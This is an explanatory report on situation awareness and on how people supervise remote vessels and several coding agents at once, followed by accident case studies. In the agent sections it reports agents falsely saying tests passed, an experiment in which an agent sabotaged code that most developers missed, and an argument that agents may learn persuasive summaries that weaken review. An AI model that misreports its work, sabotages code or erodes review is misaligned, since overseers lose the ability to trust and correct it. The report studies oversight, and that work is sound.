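To choose the timing, the company could test the same explanation 90 seconds before a manoeuvre, 10 seconds before it and just after it. It should measure separately how many bad manoeuvres operators stop and how well they predict the planner in later encounters, because the best timing for one may not be the best for the other.

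### Controlling a vessel through a delay

An operator who steers a vessel from shore faces delay in both directions. If the picture takes 5 seconds to arrive and the command takes 5 more to reach the vessel, the operator sees no response to a turn of the wheel for at least 10 seconds. A vessel at 7 km/h travels about 19 metres in that time. The operator may conclude that the first command was too weak, turn the wheel further, and then have to correct for turning too far, again with a 10-second delay.

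It is safer to send the vessel a goal, such as "stop" or "follow this track", and let an onboard controller steer. The controller can correct small errors at once, while the operator makes the decisions that can tolerate a 10-second delay.

The display can also estimate where the vessel is now. As Perry and colleagues point out, a moving object's location can be predicted from its last known position and its velocity:

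estimated position = last reported position + velocity × age of the report

If the report is 20 seconds old and the vessel was moving at 7 km/h, the estimate lies 39 metres ahead of the reported position. The estimate works well while the vessel keeps its course and speed. If the vessel stopped for a boat immediately after sending the report, the estimate is 39 metres wrong and the reported position is still correct. The chart should therefore show both positions and make clear which is the estimate.

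The vessel also needs a safe action to take if no command arrives. If the operator hasn't responded to the fishing-gear alert by the last safe moment, the vessel could stop or turn away on its own. The company would then lose some survey time because of a missed alert, rather than a vessel.

### Alerts that arrive after people have acted

An alert can also come too late because the person has already solved the problem. Hospitals face this risk with software that warns clinicians about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suppose the software alerts clinicians to 80 of 100 patients with sepsis, but they have already started treating 60 of those 80. The manufacturer can report that the software detects 80 percent of cases, although only 20 of the alerts could have led to earlier treatment.

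Some of the software's accuracy might even come from the clinicians' own judgment. If its inputs include the tests they order, it can learn that patients whose doctors order a blood culture often have sepsis. It would then raise an alert because a doctor already suspected the disease. To measure how much the software helps, a tester should count only alerts that come before clinicians order tests or start treatment, and then check whether patients receive treatment sooner than they would have without it.

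The survey company can likewise use its logs to compare when each correct alert about fishing gear reached the screen with when the operator first opened the camera, changed the vessel's course or called the trawler. Suppose 30 of 40 correct alerts came after one of these actions. Although all 40 were correct, at most 10 could have drawn the operator's attention to a hazard they weren't already dealing with.

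## Supervising several AI agents at once

The survey operator supervises four vessels, and while the operator looks at one, the other three keep working unobserved. Software developers now work in much the same way with coding agents, language models that write and test programs over many steps. Someone who switches to another system has to find out what it has been doing, so the number of systems a person can supervise depends partly on how quickly they can regain situation awareness.

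### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* to estimate how many systems one operator can supervise at once. It is based on neglect time, which is how long a system can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time, which is how long the operator spends on a system each time they attend to it.

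fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a vessel can run alone for 6 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. While it runs alone, the operator has time to visit three others, so the fan-out, the number of vessels one operator can supervise, is 6/2 + 1 = 4. If the display doesn't show what each vessel has been doing and the operator needs an extra minute per visit to work it out, the fan-out falls to 6/3 + 1 = 3.

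That extra time can be much shorter. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a display for supervising drones, allows 33 seconds for taking manual control of a drone and 5 more for regaining SA. It uses a version of the formula in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, which divides activity time by interaction time. If activity time is the interval from the start of one visit to the start of the next, the formula again gives 8 ÷ 2 = 4 for the vessels.

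Estimates of how many robots one person can handle vary widely, so an estimate from one task is a poor guide to another. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded 8 to 12 robots, while Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, cite studies in which operators had difficulty with three or more vehicles.

### What the formula leaves out

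With a fan-out of four, the operator is always busy, and the schedule works only if the vessels need help in turn. In practice, vessels may need help at random times, say 6 minutes after the operator's last visit on average, with visits that average 2 minutes. If both times follow an exponential distribution, as queueing theory usually assumes, a vessel that needs help waits about 2.1 minutes on average for the operator, even though the operator is idle a fifth of the time. With three vessels, the average wait is still 1.2 minutes. The average wait with four vessels is longer than the 120 seconds that the fishing-gear alert in the last section allowed from detection to action.

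Such delays can occur even when average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated that ten robots learning simple tasks would take up 8.5 to 30.8 percent of one operator's time, depending on the task, but noted that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long the waits can be.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009) lists three reasons a drone waits: the operator is solving its problem, is dealing with other drones, or has yet to respond to a new situation. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that accounting for these waits cut the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67 percent, and that loss of situation awareness (SA) caused most of the delay. Even when the drones were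 highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, waiting due to lost SA cut the number by 36 percent.

The formula also assumes that someone knows when neglect time is over, which is false when the planner on vessel 3 has missed a net. Fan-out is best treated as an upper limit on how many vessels to try in a simulator.

### How fast agents write and people read

Coding agents add another difficulty because they produce text faster than anyone can read it. The best figures on their speed come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 4,300 sessions by 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The typical output rate was 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, with a token averaging about three-quarters of an English word.

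*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares these rates with a reading speed of 238 words per minute, taken from Marc Brysbaert's review of how fast adults read English non-fiction. That is about 5.3 tokens per second, so the agents write six to nine times as fast as people read.

This comparison overstates the gap because agents spend much of their time running commands, and they write nothing while doing so. Averaged over the total time agents spent on requests, the output in Zhu and colleagues' data comes to about 19 tokens per second, or 3.5 times reading speed. Some of that output (41 percent for Codex) is also internal reasoning, which the logs store only in encrypted form. But most people read code more slowly than prose, and someone with three agents has three streams to follow.

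Long and colleagues also repeat a claim that agents generate output 5 to 7 times faster than people can read or comprehend it. The claim comes from *Your Agent Writes Faster Than You Can Read*, a blog post by a single developer (Crosley, 2026). Crosley's agent changed 140 to 200 lines of code per minute, while Crosley wrote 20 to 40 during focused work. Both figures are writing speeds, so the comparison doesn't measure how fast people read. Crosley calls the numbers illustrative.

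The amount of text per request is more useful for planning. In Zhu and colleagues' data, an average request took 4.3 minutes and produced about 4,800 tokens, or roughly 3,600 words. An Anthropic report that Long and colleagues cite gives a similar length, 3,200 words, and 12 actions per task. Reading 3,600 words takes 15 minutes, so a developer who read everything would have a fan-out of 4.3/15 + 1, or about 1.3, and couldn't keep up with two agents. A developer who spent 2 minutes on each request could manage three.

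The median pause before a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, which was probably too short to read all the text. These figures can't show how much developers read, though, because a few very long requests raise the average amount of text and nobody recorded what developers did during the pauses.

### The ParallelPilot experiment

Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, first interviewed 14 developers there who regularly ran several agents at once, most commonly three. Developers often started a second agent because they were waiting for the first, and then had trouble keeping track. One couldn't remember what they had told an agent in another window. They most often missed agents' errors and questions, which needed an immediate response, so an agent might sit idle until someone happened to look at its window.

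The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a tool with three parts:

- A planner finds tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes which to run in parallel.
- A log records each agent's work and summarises it at two levels of detail.
- A dashboard shows which agents are running, have finished or need attention, with a button that opens the agent's own window.

Sixteen developers tried to complete six small programming tasks in 20 minutes, once with ParallelPilot and once with only GitHub Copilot, a standard coding assistant. They worked on a different project each time, and half used ParallelPilot first.

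| Measure (average) | Without | With | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 | Yes |
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | Yes |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (out of 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Clear picture of overall progress (out of 7) | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on (out of 7) | 4.00 | 5.06 | Not after correcting for the number of tests |
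| Interventions redirected the agent (out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |
| Felt in control (out of 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |

Throughput rose by 63 percent with ParallelPilot, and the true benefit may be larger. Fourteen of the 16 participants finished all six tasks with the tool, so they could not do more. Six of the eight who used it first also said they applied what they had learned from it when they worked without it, which may have reduced the measured difference.

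However, the experiment measured speed, not code quality. The researchers checked that each completed task had led to a real change in the program, but participants didn't have to review the code. Participants also rated their own awareness, so those results have the same weaknesses as SART. With only 16 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in control.

### Progress and understanding

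ParallelPilot notified developers when an agent had finished or was waiting for an answer. These notifications mostly support the perception level of SA, and a green "completed" label doesn't help with comprehension or projection.

Crosley describes an agent that changed 47 files in 9 minutes, with all the tests passing. Three days later, a colleague asked why the payment service now retried failed requests at fixed intervals, when it used to wait longer after each failure. Crosley had approved the agent's work without knowing about this change, and any progress display would have correctly shown that the job was done.

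Some of ParallelPilot's users thought the tool had weakened their understanding. Two said that when they switched between agents without it, they had to reconstruct what each was doing, which reinforced their memory. Another reported "giving up my internal representation", and one became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely.

This complicates the fan-out calculation. The formula counts the extra minute that left the survey company's operator able to supervise one fewer vessel only as lost time, but the operator may use that minute to update their mental model. A tool that removes it lets the operator supervise more vessels but may leave them less able to take one over. However, this evidence comes from a few participants' remarks after 20-minute sessions, and Long and colleagues did not test what participants understood. They could have asked, before participants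 saw the code again, which files each agent had changed and how the program would behave in a new case.

### How developers oversee agents in practice

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them from Microsoft. These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They did most of their oversight beforehand, by restricting what the agent could do and agreeing on a plan with it, and afterwards, by reviewing the result.

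Few of them had time to review everything, so they relied on shortcuts:

- If the plan looked good, they assumed the agent had followed it.
- If the code passed its tests, they assumed it was correct.
- They skimmed summaries and code for anything odd.
- When they didn't know the programming language or library, they trusted the agent.

Each shortcut fails in a predictable way. The tests in Crosley's case passed because none covered the timing of retries. Agents can also misreport test results. Crosley reran the tests after each of about 400 sessions, and 23 times they failed although the agent had reported that they passed. Trusting the agent in areas the developer doesn't know well is the riskiest shortcut, because the developer is least likely to notice a mistake there.

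Not everyone used these shortcuts for important work. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes, where a mistake would do little harm.

The interviews suggest another reason why ParallelPilot didn't improve redirection. Some developers found that an agent that had gone wrong didn't recover when they corrected it, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. If agents are hard to redirect, better awareness alone won't help much. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and participants mostly gave agents small tasks. People who delegate longer tasks may have more reason to watch them.

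In Codex usage data, Zhu and colleagues could measure the delay not caused by running the command itself for about 253,000 actions. They suspect that waiting for approval explains some of the longest delays. But for 90 percent of the actions, the delay was 0.24 seconds or less, which is too short for a person to read and approve a request, so no one considered those actions individually when they ran.

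Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their program. Even with explicit warnings, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of AI agents damages the abilities people need to oversee them. They say that agents produce more than people can review and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention, and that people lose the skill to judge the work as they do less of it themselves. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve, which weakens oversight further.

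The argument applies the out-of-the-loop problem to AI agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues present no experiment of their own, but some steps of their argument can be tested against the evidence above.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents produce more than people can review | Strong: an average request would take about 15 minutes to read |
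| People stop examining what agents do | Fairly strong: the interviews and the Codex delays agree, but some people still read every line |
| Overseers understand the work less | Weak: a few remarks by ParallelPilot's users, and Crosley's account |
| Overseers lose skills over months or years | None from these studies, which were too short or didn't measure skill |
| Training on approvals makes agents harder to oversee | None here: Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" |

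The field study is not fully independent of the other paper, because Passi is an author of both. It also contains some evidence against the argument. Developers who set limits and draft plans use their judgement before the agent starts, and relying on tests for a prototype can be a sensible use of time. Looking less often therefore doesn't by itself mean that a developer's judgement has become worse.

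Mitchell and colleagues support their claim about loss of skill with research on other uses of automation and AI, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. It is unclear whether this applies to experienced developers who supervise agents all day. To find out, researchers could follow developers for a year, have half of them regularly write code without AI, and compare how many planted mistakes each group finds.

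Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. The second point is stronger, because updates can make an operator's mental model out of date. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs help, but argue that no interface can make up for a tired reviewer or a manager who rewards only speed.

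The evidence supports the claim that current agents leave overseers poorly equipped. It doesn't yet show that overseeing agents damages people's abilities, but a company that waits for proof may by then have no one on staff who can still do the work without agents.

### Summaries with a path to the evidence

A summary saves reading time, but the reader needs a quick way to check it. Long and colleagues recommend a short path from an agent's status to the code and decisions behind it. A vessel's summary, such as "gave way to boat, line resumed", could link to the camera recording at the moment the vessel slowed.

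A link helps only if people use it, and some ParallelPilot participants inspected less even though a button opened the agent's window. Crosley's remedy is to end every session by reading in full the three files that changed most. This guarantees some real reading, but the largest changes aren't always the riskiest, and the retry problem was on line 847 of the 31st file. It might be better to read one file chosen by risk, such as one that handles payments, and one chosen at random. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking summaries against the raw log of actions, which software can do for simple facts such as which files the agent deleted.

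### Ranked requests for attention

When several systems need help at once, the order in which the operator attends to them matters. For example, an operator might finish helping one system and find three requests, listed in order of arrival.

| Request | Time needed | Must finish within |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel 1: repeat this survey line? | 2 min | 20 min |
| Vessel 2: turn for home? | 2 min | 6 min |
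| Vessel 3: fishing gear ahead | 1 min | 1.5 min |

If the operator handled the requests in order of arrival, they would finish with vessel 3 after 5 minutes, much too late. If they handled them in order of deadline, they would finish with vessel 3 after 1 minute, vessel 2 after 3 and vessel 1 after 5, all in time. The display should put the request with the worst consequences first if the operator couldn't meet every deadline.

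ParallelPilot's users noticed far more often that an agent needed them, which suggests that such a list would help. But a vessel whose planner has missed a net won't appear on the list, and the better the list works for everything else, the less reason the operator has to look at that vessel. The display should therefore also prompt the operator to check vessels that aren't on the list, more often when a trawler is nearby.

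### Fewer and better-placed approvals

An average request in Zhu and colleagues' data involved 10.8 actions in 4.3 minutes. If three agents worked at that rate and each action needed approval, the developer would have to decide on one every 8 seconds, enough time to read about 32 words. Developers in that position will probably approve nearly everything.

Removing approvals altogether can also cause problems. Rebensky and colleagues cite drone research in which performance improved more when the system asked for consent than under manual control or full autonomy. They suggest that full autonomy left operators too far out of the loop.

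Mitchell and colleagues propose setting limits within which an agent may act freely, grouping related actions for a person to review together, and requiring approval before an action with serious consequences. Suppose the three agents take 450 actions in an hour, and 15 of those are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or publishing code. If only those 15 required approval, the developer would have an average of 4 minutes for each. For the most serious ones, the developer could also record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation.

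It is hard to decide in advance which actions matter. The change to the payment service was a routine, easily undone file edit that would not have prompted a question. Approving a plan at the start doesn't solve this, because the agent may depart from the plan or make a harmful choice that the plan didn't include.

| Remedy | Helps most with | Leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with a link to the evidence | Understanding work that the person chooses to inspect | Work that looks fine in the summary |
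| Ranked requests | Errors, questions and deadlines | Systems that are wrong but don't ask for help |
| Fewer, better-placed approvals | Serious actions that someone foresaw | Small actions with unexpected effects |

The remedies work best together, since ranking requests frees time for the overseer to inspect quiet agents. To check that people do inspect them, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors and counting how many the overseer catches. They also suggest monitoring whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same, but warn that managers could misuse such data to judge employees' performance.

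The survey company could plant errors in its simulator before deciding how many vessels to assign each operator. Suppose operators catch 18 of 20 silent planner failures with three vessels but only 11 of 20 with four, and answer every request on time in both cases. The company should then stay with three vessels, even though the fan-out formula and the request log would both support four.

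## Finding out what information failed after an accident

Suppose vessel 3 hits a trawler's net even though the company has fitted a fishing-gear detector. The first explanation will probably be that the operator wasn't paying attention. To find out whether better information could have prevented the accident, an investigator has to compare what was in the water with what the operator could have known about it at each moment.

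### Rebuilding the operator's view

The investigator can draw up a table with a row for each moment when something changed and a column for each kind of evidence. Camera recordings and the trawler's own track show what was true, the detector's log shows what the system registered, and the message log shows what reached the screen. The last column is for the operator, and to fill it the investigator needs to know which vessel the operator was looking at and what else was going on. The investigator has to match the clocks first, since a 30-second difference between ship and shore could reverse the order of two events.

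| Time left to act | What was true | What the system had registered | What the display showed | What the operator could have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 s | A net lay across the line | A boat | "Giving way to boat" | A boat was near vessel 3 |
| 90 s | The same | A boat and a net | "Giving way to boat" | Nothing new |
| 40 s | The same | A boat and a net | "Fishing gear ahead", ninth in a list of ten messages | There was a net, if they read down the list |

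Accuracy failed first, because the detector missed the net when 120 seconds were left. It found the net 30 seconds later, and the operator needs about 75 seconds to notice an alert, understand it and act. If the message had taken the usual 5 seconds to reach shore, the operator would have had 85 seconds. Instead it took 50 seconds, which left 40, too few even for an operator who read it at once. The late message therefore mattered more than the missed detection or the crowded list. The investigator should ask which quality failed first, and then which repair would have left the operator enough time.

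The last column is the hardest to fill in fairly. In *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, Dekker (2002) separates data that were physically available from data that people could have observed, given their other tasks and where their attention was. In 1995 an airliner turned left towards mountains near Cali, Colombia, and crashed. Boeing later listed what would have indicated the turn, including the map display, bank angle and headings. The list shows that the data were available, but it doesn't explain why the crew didn't notice the turn.

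Dekker blames hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. The Cali investigators, for example, combined remarks from more than half an hour of flight to show that the crew were in a hurry, although each remark had its own context. Investigators also list what people could have done differently, or compare their behaviour with rules looked up afterwards. Dekker accepts that asking what could have gone differently helps to find countermeasures, but he does not think it explains why people acted as they did.

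The survey company could check for this bias by replaying the encounter to other operators, without telling them how it ended, and stopping at 90 seconds. If most of them also leave vessel 3 alone, inattention is a poor explanation.

### Endsley's types of error

Endsley also devised a taxonomy of ten types of SA error, divided among the three levels. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) applied it to incidents that German hospital staff had reported anonymously, and their examples illustrate the types.

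| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data not available, or forgotten | An anaesthetist didn't know that an infusion line was full of concentrated adrenaline |
| 1 | Data hard to detect | A pump displayed the name of the drug in small print |
| 1 | Failure to monitor | Staff moved a patient without a monitor and found very low blood pressure on arrival |
| 1 | Misperception | Someone mistook a starch solution for saline because the two looked alike |
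| 2 | Missing or incomplete mental model | A surgical stapler trapped a suction catheter that the anaesthetist had inserted |
| 2 | Wrong mental model | Staff unfamiliar with a pump gave an accidental dose |
| 2 | Reliance on default values | A nurse prepared ketamine at the usual strength, although the order specified another |
| 3 | Missing or incomplete mental model | A scar from an earlier tracheostomy didn't lead the anaesthetist to expect a difficult intubation |
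| 3 | Expecting current trends to continue | A patient who had been stable collapsed after surgeons inserted bone cement |

Schulz and colleagues found an SA error in 163 of the 200 incidents (81.5 percent). They classed 76 as errors of perception, 63 as errors of comprehension and 24 as errors of projection.

The total number of SA errors is more reliable than their division into levels. Before any discussion, the two raters agreed on whether there was an SA error in 90 percent of cases, but on its level in only 67 percent. When related errors occurred at several levels, they counted only the lowest, which raises the share for perception. That share was still much smaller than in an earlier analysis of 143 aviation incidents, which attributed 76.3 percent of errors to perception, 20.3 percent to comprehension and 3.4 percent to projection. Schulz and colleagues suggest that pilots always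 have the same instruments, while anaesthetists have to seek out information and decide which monitoring a patient needs. They also suspect gaps in training.

A drawback of the taxonomy for anyone looking for faults in information is that it counts "data not available" as an SA error, although the person may have done nothing wrong. In the adrenaline case, the raters couldn't tell whether the handover had left out the fact or the anaesthetist had forgotten it, and the two failures need different remedies. An investigator should note the evidence for each classification, and leave the classification open when the evidence fits two types.

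### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus airliner, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

The crew believed that a fighter was descending towards them at 450 knots. The ship's records showed a much slower aircraft that was climbing, according to ABC's account of the official report in the Los Angeles Times article *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. The Aegis combat system had therefore recorded the aircraft's speed and climb correctly, but the crew did not get this information from the display. Although nothing had malfunctioned, the display had a fault of interpretability. It gave altitude as a number without its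 trend, so the crew had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

Correcting the altitude report might not have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain fired, after a superior had given permission. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Crowe also argued that the crew would have treated the aircraft as a threat even if nobody had reported a military identification signal, because the ship's rule was "unidentified, assumed hostile". Crowe was defending the crew, but the timing of the descent report is still relevant.

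The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The crew may have seen what they expected to see. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* describes a General Accounting Office report that had complained that operational tests of Aegis lacked stress training, which might have prepared operators for such a situation. A display that people misread in combat is partly a design problem, although early leaks had presented the findings as a choice between blaming the crew and blaming the machine.

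### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Time before impact | What the system registered | What it told the operator |
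|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | An object, classified as a vehicle | Nothing |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The same object, reclassified several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else | Nothing |
| 1.2 s | A bicycle in the car's path; the software held back any response for one second | Nothing |
| 0.2 s | The same; the car began to slow down | A warning sound |

Accuracy failed first, because the software didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Timeliness failed next. The system had tracked an object for more than five seconds before it gave a warning, which came too late for anyone to use. But warning about every object the software couldn't classify would have produced many false alarms, and Uber had introduced the one-second delay to avoid needless braking.

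According to the NTSB, the operator could see the road without the warning but had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least brake. The NTSB gave this distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while the automation was driving. The operator's error fits "failure to monitor" in Endsley's taxonomy, but an investigator who recorded only that would have missed most of what Uber could fix.

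### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because the single sensor it relied on wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

The Lion Air crew's displays showed the consequences of the fault but not its cause. The pilots had a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings, but no indication that MCAS was acting. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on this aircraft because Boeing's software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional indicator. The flight manuals didn't describe MCAS, so the pilots had no mental model that could connect the symptoms.

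Indonesia's final report (2019) shows that a different crew had some of the missing information the day before. They had the same fault on the same aircraft, with a third pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the electric trim, which moves the tail surface that MCAS was using, and landed safely. Their defect report didn't mention the stall warning or that they had switched off the trim. The next morning's crew countered the nose-down movements more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed about 12 minutes after take-off.

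The Ethiopian crash shows that knowing about a fault may not be enough. By then Boeing had told airlines which procedure to use, and the crew did switch off the electric trim. But the engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to move the tail surface by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Accuracy failed first on both flights because the sensor reading was wrong. On Flight 610, interpretability failed next, and the incomplete defect report removed a chance to recover. Other causes include a design with no second sensor to check the first, and Lion Air's poorly calibrated replacement sensor. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to an unexpected MCAS movement without simulating the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

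Official investigators disagree about how much each of these causes contributed. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, the American and French accident agencies objected that it gave too little attention to the crew's actions.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. This makes it weaker evidence than a published report, and readers can't check what the officials left out.

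- By 2017, satellite images showed walls separating the school from a military compound.
- In 2018, images showed a football pitch and play markings.
- In 2019, an American analyst noted changes to the site, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main database for targeting.
- In later years, staff looked at the building again without correcting the database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.
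- In February 2026, the site was still listed as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and planners selected it for the first day.

The first failure was in currency, because the entry had once been correct but was years out of date. The analyst's note could have corrected the entry, but it never reached the people who chose the targets. The age of the satellite images is less clear. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting staff relied on images about seven years old that didn't show the school. Images from 2019 should have shown the play markings visible in 2018, so the staff used images that were either older or too poor to interpret.

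Planners worked with Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 data sources and helped cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said that some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because a system can work as its maker intended while its users hold a false mental model of what it checks. Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that such a check was feasible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

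The Pentagon had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, leaving one person at the command that carried out the strike. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. More than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, and the officials said the rush to finalise them contributed to the error.

The Pentagon had still not released its report by 21 September, according to the Los Angeles Times, although the officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. That month, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target.

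### Is "loss of situation awareness" a cause?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to explanations such as "the operators lost situation awareness (SA)," which an investigator could give in all four cases. They argue that such concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking a problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove them wrong, and that people apply them too widely. Their main example is complacency, but Dekker later made the same case against SA. Loss of SA can't explain a crash if the crash is the only evidence that the pilot lost it.

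*The danger of losing situation awareness* (Dekker, 2015) describes the phrase "lost situation awareness" as a judgement that "we know more about the situation now than other people apparently did back then". Anyone who knows the outcome can find some fact that the operator lacked. Dekker also worries about the legal consequences, and cites a criminal case in which prosecutors argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore negligent in causing two deaths.

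Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008. They cited many experiments on SA, workload and trust, and argued that researchers can measure all three with behavioural, physiological and subjective methods. They also argued that SA is distinct from performance and helps predict it.

The reply works for experiments. A tester who uses SAGAT records what operators know before anyone sees how the task ends, so the score can turn out to be unrelated to performance. The average correlation is modest, as the section on testing showed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the concept is merely another name for the outcome. But Dekker's objection is right about reports by investigators who have no such measurement and infer from the accident itself that operators had lost awareness.

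According to *Situation awareness* (Carsten and Vanderhaegen, 2015), Endsley has rejected the idea that the concept implies blaming the operator. In *Broken components versus broken systems*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton want to keep the concept but attribute the loss of awareness to the whole system. They discuss a truck driver who drove into the path of a train at Kerang, Australia, in a collision that killed 11 passengers. Prosecutors charged the driver, and a jury acquitted him. He had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. Features of the site hid the train from view, and earlier near misses there had not been communicated across the rail system. These facts explain the collision far better than the driver's lack of awareness does. Saying that "the system lost situation awareness" adds little to them, and could become as circular as saying that the driver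 lost it.

Three uses of the concept survive the objection:

- Designers can use it to list what an operator needs to know.
- Testers can measure it before they know the outcome.
- Investigators can use it to describe a specific false belief that somebody recorded at the time, such as the radio or voice report that an aircraft was descending when it was climbing.

The investigator should state in the accident report which fact the operator lacked, when and why. A sentence such as "The operator didn't know about the net because the alert took 50 seconds to arrive" gives the company something to repair. An investigator who can't write such a sentence and writes "lost situation awareness" instead only hides what the investigation failed to find.

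### What accidents can and can't show

A single accident can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. The Lion Air crash showed that one bad sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. But accidents alone can't show how much a fault raises the risk, because people rarely record the occasions when the same fault did no harm.

Suppose the survey company investigates ten net strikes and finds that the operator had a long list of messages on the screen in nine of them. Before blaming the list, the company needs to know how often it was also long when nothing went wrong.

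| | Strikes | Safe encounters, if long lists are normal | Safe encounters, if long lists are less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long list | 9 | 900 | 300 |
| Short list | 1 | 100 | 700 |

If long lists are normal, about 1 percent of encounters end in a strike whether the list is long or short, so list length doesn't help explain the strikes. In the last column, the rate is 2.9 percent with a long list and 0.14 percent with a short one, a twentyfold difference. Even that difference wouldn't prove that long lists cause strikes, since long lists and strikes might both occur mostly in crowded waters.

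The 200 anaesthesia incidents have no such comparison group, so the 81.5 percent figure doesn't show how often anaesthetists miss the same kinds of information and the patient is fine, or whether fixing a display would prevent most incidents. The reports are also voluntary, and Schulz and colleagues cite evidence that staff tend not to report severe complications that could lead to a lawsuit.

On the flight before Lion Air 610, the crew recovered from the same fault. Records of such recoveries are rare, and investigators studied this one closely because the aircraft crashed the next day. Without waiting for a crash, the survey company can save the logs from a random sample of ordinary encounters and ask operators to report each time they worked around a late, wrong or confusing message.
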